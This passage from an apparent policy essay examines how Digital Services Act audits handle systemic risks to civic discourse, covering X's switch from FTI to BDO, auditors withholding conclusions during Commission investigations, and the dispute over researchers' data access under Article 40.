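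The auditors were much less strict about systemic risks, which include harm to civic discourse. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedure, such as whether a company had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to some measure. Only X received negative opinions on its duties to assess and reduce these risks. The auditors declined to give an opinion on these duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the European Commission was already investigating.

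X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy leaves more borderline posts up but limits how far they spread. X counted the policy only as a way to reduce risk, but its first auditor, FTI Consulting, expected it to assess the risks the policy might create as well. An operator that downranks posts using a democracy score should expect the same demand. The EU's overview of the platforms' reports also warns that over-moderation may harm civic discourse, according to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*.

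X didn't carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, and it hired a different auditor, BDO, for the second round. The Act allows companies to change auditors, and other EU rules even require it. X argued that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. But BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions while the Commission investigates, and Albert suggests that X could expect BDO to follow that advice.

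In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO gives no conclusion on ten provisions, including the main duties on systemic risk and researchers' access to public data. It gives a positive or partly positive conclusion on 51 others, including Article 27, which requires platforms to tell users the main parameters of their ranking. So BDO could conclude that X had adequate systems for describing its ranking to users, but reached no view on how X handled the ranking's possible effects on public debate. The report also makes X responsible for developing benchmarks where the law needs interpreting, and notes that different acceptable benchmarks can produce materially different results.

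The later reports haven't changed this picture much. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) and Liberties found that how platforms deal with threats to civic discourse and elections did not change meaningfully between the first two rounds of risk reports. Platforms still mostly blamed outsiders rather than their own design. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that child safety dominated the third round, though it was written on December 1, before every company had published. The four topics it charts across 12 services are the guidelines on minors, age checks, generative AI and scams.

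Auditors can evidently judge substance when they are willing to, and child safety audits suggest that a clear benchmark makes this easier. The Commission issued detailed guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and most companies now compare their practices with them. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected the site's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on minors for the second year in a row. An operator could give auditors a similar benchmark for a democracy score by publishing its codebook and its tolerated error gap. The operator would still have chosen that benchmark, so an audit could establish whether the company met it but not whether it was the right one.

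Solarova, Mesarcik and colleagues (2026) examined how audits test the Act's rules on algorithms and write that little is known about whether current practice ensures compliance. Somebody outside the company should therefore be able to repeat the tests.

### The fight over researchers' access

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to a platform's data. Eligible researchers can ask the platform for public data, such as posts and their like counts. For internal data, such as the scores a ranking model gave those posts, a national regulator must first vet the researchers and send the platform a request. According to BDO's report, X had reported no cases under the second route by the end of June 2025.

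With public data, researchers could apply a published codebook to posts from both sides. But the data wouldn't show which posts the platform had moved up or down, because a post with few likes may have been dull rather than ranked low. To find that out, they would need internal data or volunteers who let a browser extension record their feeds.

The Commission has enforced the public-data route against X, which it fined in December 2025 partly for restricting researchers. *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) cites a tracker of applications to X in which no researcher had been granted direct access. X's first set of remedies was inadequate, and the Commission accepted a revised set on July 15, 2026. X promised free access to adequate volumes of data through an API, which lets software request data directly. It also promised faster screening of applicants and terms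 of service that no longer forbid eligible researchers to collect public data automatically.

An external auditor must assess the changes X promised, and X must carry out any recommendations in full, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. This is much stricter than the ordinary Article 37 audit, whose recommendations on systemic risk X had declined to follow. Even so, the board of national regulators that advises the Commission considered X's audit measures insufficient. Pala (2026), in *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches*, reports that the board called X's original plan "overall inadequate".

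X has six months from July to make the changes, and the audit comes after that. Samuel thinks the only real test is for researchers to apply and record what happens. The US government has said it will join Elon Musk in trying to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

Regulators can compel access that nobody else can, but their investigations are slow. The Commission opened its inquiry into X's recommender systems in December 2023 and widened it in January 2026, when a case over TikTok's data access was also still open, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. During such an inquiry, auditors who follow the industry group's advice will give no opinion on the same duties, so an official investigation can leave the public with less outside scrutiny for years. The Commission could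 prevent this, without ruling on what counts as anti-democratic, by telling auditors that they must reach a conclusion anyway.
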